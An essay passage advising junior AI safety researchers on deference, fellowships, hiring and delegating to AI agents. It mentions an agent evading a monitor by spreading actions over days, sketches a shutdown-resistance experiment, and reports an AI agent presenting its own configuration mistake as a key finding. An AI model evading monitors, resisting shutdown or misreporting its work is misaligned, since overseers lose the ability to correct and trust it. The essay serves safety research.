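A junior contributor needs to know how seriously to take her own doubts. Suppose 10 out of 100 projects have a fatal flaw, and she would notice it in half of them. Because she is inexperienced, she would also think she saw a fatal flaw in 20% of the 90 sound projects. She would be right about 5 projects and wrong about 18, so when she thinks she has found a fatal flaw, there's about a 22% chance that she has.

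Quitting over a 22% chance of a flaw would be a mistake, and so would keeping quiet. If the project has 120 working days left and the flaw would make all of them worthless, the expected loss is about 26 days, so a two-day check that settles the question is well worth doing.

A better model of AI risk would make a junior contributor's alarms more reliable and easier to check. If she saw fatal flaws in only 5% of sound projects, slightly more than half of her alarms would be right. Her supervisor can't test a vague doubt about whether the project is useful. But if she says that the monitor reads one day's records at a time, so a patient agent would spread its actions over a week, the supervisor can test that within days.

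If a supervisor listens to a junior contributor's objection and decides to carry on, the junior can do what the supervisor decided while still thinking it's a mistake. One effective altruist who has written about deference distinguishes deferring to people about what is true from deferring to their authority. People who build a large piece of software rarely agree on all of its basic design, but they need somebody to settle it so that they can all build the same thing. The junior can also write down what result would prove her right, and raise the matter again if that result appears.

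If a junior contributor finds a flaw and her supervisor still won't listen, she can leave, but two months into a three-month fellowship she'd be giving up the paper and probably the reference. A lead who wants to hear about flaws therefore has to ask, because the people most likely to see them risk the most by insisting.

### New ideas and borrowed opinions

A junior contributor on an established project needs original ideas less than a lead does. She can suggest a better test or an explanation for an odd result, and both depend mainly on knowing the project well. She can develop her own research agenda later. The studies of scientific careers found some advantages in starting close to a mentor's work and moving away later.

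Shah described moving from research helper to research lead as possible but relatively uncommon. A junior contributor who hopes to do it will probably need to practise choosing problems, since a helper's job doesn't require much of that. An engineer who enjoys making other people's ideas work doesn't need that practice, and nobody should treat this as a failing.

The last of the four reasons, keeping the field from settling on a few unexamined hypotheses, weakens the most for junior contributors. Twenty juniors who carry out one lead's plan are all testing that plan, whatever they privately believe. Variety in the hypotheses being tested has to come from leads and their funders. A junior can help mainly by not giving the impression that more people have independently endorsed the plan than actually have.

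Emrik thought it fairly harmless to defer to people who know better, provided nobody then defers to you. Emrik was also optimistic about effective altruists, because their opinions mostly pass from people with high status to people with low status, and so seldom travel in a circle and get counted again. But in Nanda's story of Alice, Bob and Charlie, Charlie counts Alice's opinion three times even though no opinion travels in a circle. It's also hard to stop people from deferring to you, as Ada found. A junior at a famous AI company will often meet people who assume that she has thought it all through. She can honestly tell them that she joined because Alice recommended it, and she doesn't need her own model of AI risk to say so.

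### What fellowships leave room for

Many juniors get their first project through a fellowship of a few months. The 2026 post about fellows who don't feel confused enough was written by someone who had talked one-to-one with roughly 75 fellows at the ERA, IAPS, GovAI, LASR and Pivotal programmes. Most worked on AI governance rather than technical research. The writer thought a large fraction couldn't explain a single threat model step by step, couldn't predict what a leading alignment researcher would say about a new question, and hadn't written down their own threat model to see where they got stuck. The writer admitted to being much the same, and so thought they might be projecting.

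The post blames the way fellowships work. They last 8 to 12 weeks, which is barely long enough to start a project, let alone question its assumptions. Most pair each fellow with a mentor who already has an agenda, and a good mentee finishes a well-defined piece of it. A fellow who spent three weeks asking whether the agenda made sense would be breaking an unspoken agreement, although quite a few mentors let fellows do more or less what they want.

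Fellows also need jobs afterwards, and a finished paper is easier to put on an application than a better understanding of when alignment is hard. Finally, it's embarrassing to tell a mentor at a selective AI safety programme that you don't know why superintelligence would be dangerous, so the most confused people are the least likely to admit it.

The post relies on impressions from career chats and casual conversations, and nobody tested the fellows. Someone who struggles to say in conversation how hard alignment is might do much better in writing. On the other hand, if confused people hide their confusion, there may be more of them than the writer noticed. More importantly, the writer didn't compare the research of fellows who could explain a threat model with the research of those who couldn't, so the post is decent evidence that fellows lack models of AI risk but very weak evidence that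 their work suffers for it.

The writer also raised a good objection, that the best way to build a model may be to do a lot of research with good mentors, run experiments and hit dead ends. The writer called this partly true, and would rather have a programme that presses people for output than one that produces 30 deeply confused people and no papers. The writer also held the argument more strongly for governance than for technical work. That seems right, because a fellow who proposes rules for powerful AI systems can hardly say what the rules should prevent without a threat model, while a technical fellow can at least get a clear answer from an experiment.

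One reader replied to the post with a short threat model. If people build something that is smarter than any human, pursues goals, learns from experience and is easy to copy, it will outcompete them and they will lose control of their future. The reader found this neither deep nor confusing, and could usually explain it to anyone who knew a little evolutionary biology or colonial history. It would pass the post's test of explaining one threat model to a smart outsider, but the reader's main recommendation was that people should not build superintelligence, which doesn't help Bob write 200 examples for a monitor. He needs to know how an agent might act against the people running it in an ordinary week at work. A junior can therefore have a good argument that AI is dangerous and still lack the part of the model that the project depends on.

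A fellowship can make room for this and still produce output. The post suggests spending perhaps five hours a week reading one senior researcher closely, until you can predict that person's answers. That is an eighth of a 40-hour week, close to the 10% that Nanda recommends in the long run, and adds up to 50 hours over a ten-week fellowship. For a junior on an assigned project, the obvious person to read is whoever assigned it. The MATS training that Wentworth ran in 2022 devoted a much larger share of its time to thinking, which suits people who hope to lead research but would be a poor fit for someone who came to help finish Alice's monitor.

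### What employers ask for

Advice about getting hired puts skill first. *AI safety technical research*, an 80,000 Hours career guide that Shah helped review, says strong software engineers could apply now for empirical research jobs, even without a machine learning background. It says future research leads are likely to be people who could get into a top-ten PhD programme in machine learning. In *AGI safety career advice*, Ngo adds that deep learning is a shallower subject than people from physics and mathematics tend to expect. He says they can start research with first-year university mathematics but need to be able to code. He thinks people in engineering-heavy jobs can most easily put off learning the basic ideas of alignment.

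Shah told Wiblin in December 2025 that his team needed people to do the obvious thing and finish it, which in practice meant more software engineering and less machine learning research. Even so, these people have to be careful that they haven't just tuned a safety measure to pass their own test.

Understanding can matter even if employers seldom ask for it, because interviewers can only test some of what matters. The Timaeus research lead points out that programming interviews often use puzzles unlike the daily work because they let an employer rule out weak candidates quickly. Nobody has an equally quick way to find out whether an applicant would notice that the examples for a monitor are too easy. Employers may also expect to teach what they don't test, which is sensible if the supervisor has time.

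The same writer once spent a long time trying to work out which kind of AI safety work was most important, and now considers that the wrong question for a first job. The writer thinks governance can provide some time, testing and controlling AI systems can provide more, and interpretability might then work for long enough for other solutions to mature. No single area is enough, so a newcomer should pick something sensible that suits them and keep thinking. Some areas may still need another person more than others do, since some may be crowded and others nearly empty. But a junior who chooses by fit can correct the choice later, and a first job makes the next one easier to get.

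The writer also warns newcomers about persuasive experts. An expert has heard most objections dozens of times and has an answer ready, so a newcomer's objection will sound naive even if it's good. The writer advises newcomers to start out somewhat sceptical of everybody. Losing an argument to Alice isn't much evidence that she's right, so a junior contributor can remain sceptical and still work hard on her project.

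### When AI agents do the junior's work

AI agents are taking over much of the work that juniors used to do. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, saw it as the automated research intern he had wanted. In November, Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported OpenAI's figures for how much agents could do alone. The agents finished 46% of research tasks of two to four hours and did well at checking on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model. OpenAI still described humans as central to the work.

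The research group Epoch AI tested AI agents on its own staff's work and graded them by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of those standards on average. They did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at those that required judgment. Epoch had already dropped one basic charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try and the staff had begun to automate it.

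GPT-6 Astra made a mistake that a junior researcher could easily have made. In a small pilot experiment on other models, it set the limit on output length too low, so 22% of the runs gave no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Choosing that limit is the kind of small decision a supervisor never sees. To catch the mistake, someone has to look at the empty answers and remember that the pilot was meant to measure the models' ability rather than how much they could fit within a short limit.

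Newer models still have this problem. Hong (2026) tested six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* and found that none met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a serious weakness in an assistant that is supposed to check its own work.

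Inventing a method seems harder still. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which agents tried to discover a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. With thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, their best attempts achieved 15% of the paper's improvement.

Suppose a project used to take a junior contributor 100 hours, with 80 spent carrying it out and 20 spent deciding what to do and checking the results. If agents now do three quarters of the carrying out, the junior works 40 hours and spends half of them deciding and checking, up from 20%. Checking the agents' work takes extra time, which raises that share further. The project also produces results faster, so the supervisor sees a smaller fraction of them.

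A junior who delegates to an agent is now also in Alice's position. When Bob tells an agent to "write 200 examples of bad behavior", he gives it about as much information as Alice gave him with the word "robustness". The agent may produce 200 tidy examples of the wrong thing within minutes. Bob has to know what the examples are for to ask for the right ones and recognise a bad set. So agents make it more important for a junior to understand the project, even though they reduce the hours of skilled work it needs.

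This might not last. Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 65% in October and version 5.2 averaged 82% in November, though the two averages may not be comparable. If agents come to judge experiments as well as experienced researchers do, a supervisor may not need a junior to check them, and juniors will have to offer something else or become ready to lead research sooner. Before any of these models existed, Shah said that his team needed implementers, and it's unclear how much of that need remains. Some probably does, because anyone who adds a safety measure to Gemini has to get many colleagues with other goals for the model to accept it.

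Delegating work to agents also deprives juniors of practice. A junior who has never spent a day tracing a problem to a text limit they set badly may not think to check the limit when an agent sets it. It seems worthwhile for juniors to run the first pilot of each new kind by hand and leave the repeats to agents. A supervisor who only wants quick results has little reason to suggest this, so the junior may have to ask for it.

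### What a junior should be able to explain

Shah has suggested that people in policy, operations and community building, who he thinks need less of a model than researchers do, should at least understand the arguments well enough to respond sensibly to new questions. One test he has considered is whether they can describe an experiment that would show an AI system seeking something, such as power or its own survival, because it helps with another goal. The description has to be detailed enough for a programmer to build the experiment today.

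Suppose a simulated robot earns points for collecting coins, and a person sometimes walks over and switches it off. A programmer trains the robot and records how often it blocks the switch. The programmer then trains a second robot the same way, except that it keeps earning points at the usual rate while it is off. If only the first robot learns to block the switch, it was probably doing so to keep earning points. Someone who can come up with the second robot understands quite well the argument that an AI may resist being switched off because it could then no longer pursue its goal.

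A junior researcher should be able to connect an argument of this sort to the project. Half a page is enough. Bob might write:

> Companies are starting to let AI agents work on internal code for days at a time. An agent with a bad goal could use this access to weaken the systems that watch it. Our monitor reads what the agents do and alerts a person, who can stop them before they do serious damage. This week I'm testing whether it catches an agent that spreads its actions over several days. If it misses most of them, we should give it a longer history before we try a more expensive model. I'm relying on Alice's claim that agents might have goals like this, and I don't know whether the company would stop a profitable agent because of an alert.

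Bob could write this in an afternoon and ask Alice to correct it. It includes a threat model, a theory of change and a reason for this week's work, and it marks two "sorrys". It leaves out a date for AGI and any opinion on whether interpretability is more valuable than monitoring. Shah said he would disagree with anyone who expected people in less technical roles to be able to defend a detailed view of which agendas are best against criticism from senior researchers. There is little reason to expect that of Bob in his first year either.

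If he can't write the sentences about this week's test, he should stop and talk to Alice before running it. He can start work without the ones about the danger and fill them in over the next few weeks.

Bob will need more than this once his choices extend beyond the project. When he has to choose his next job, Alice can no longer decide for him, and she may be biased towards keeping him. He will also need more when she leaves, when other people start asking him what they should work on, or if he begins to supervise someone, who will ask him the questions he once asked Alice. He should start this thinking a few months ahead, because it is hard to do in the week before a deadline.

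Bob's first attempt at breaking down the argument for AI safety won't last. Shah expects newcomers to choose the wrong parts, even at the top level, and to change them over time. After years of work, he and Shlegeris still divide the argument differently from each other. Bob can avoid some rewriting by starting with the two claims he marked, since he already knows his project depends on them.
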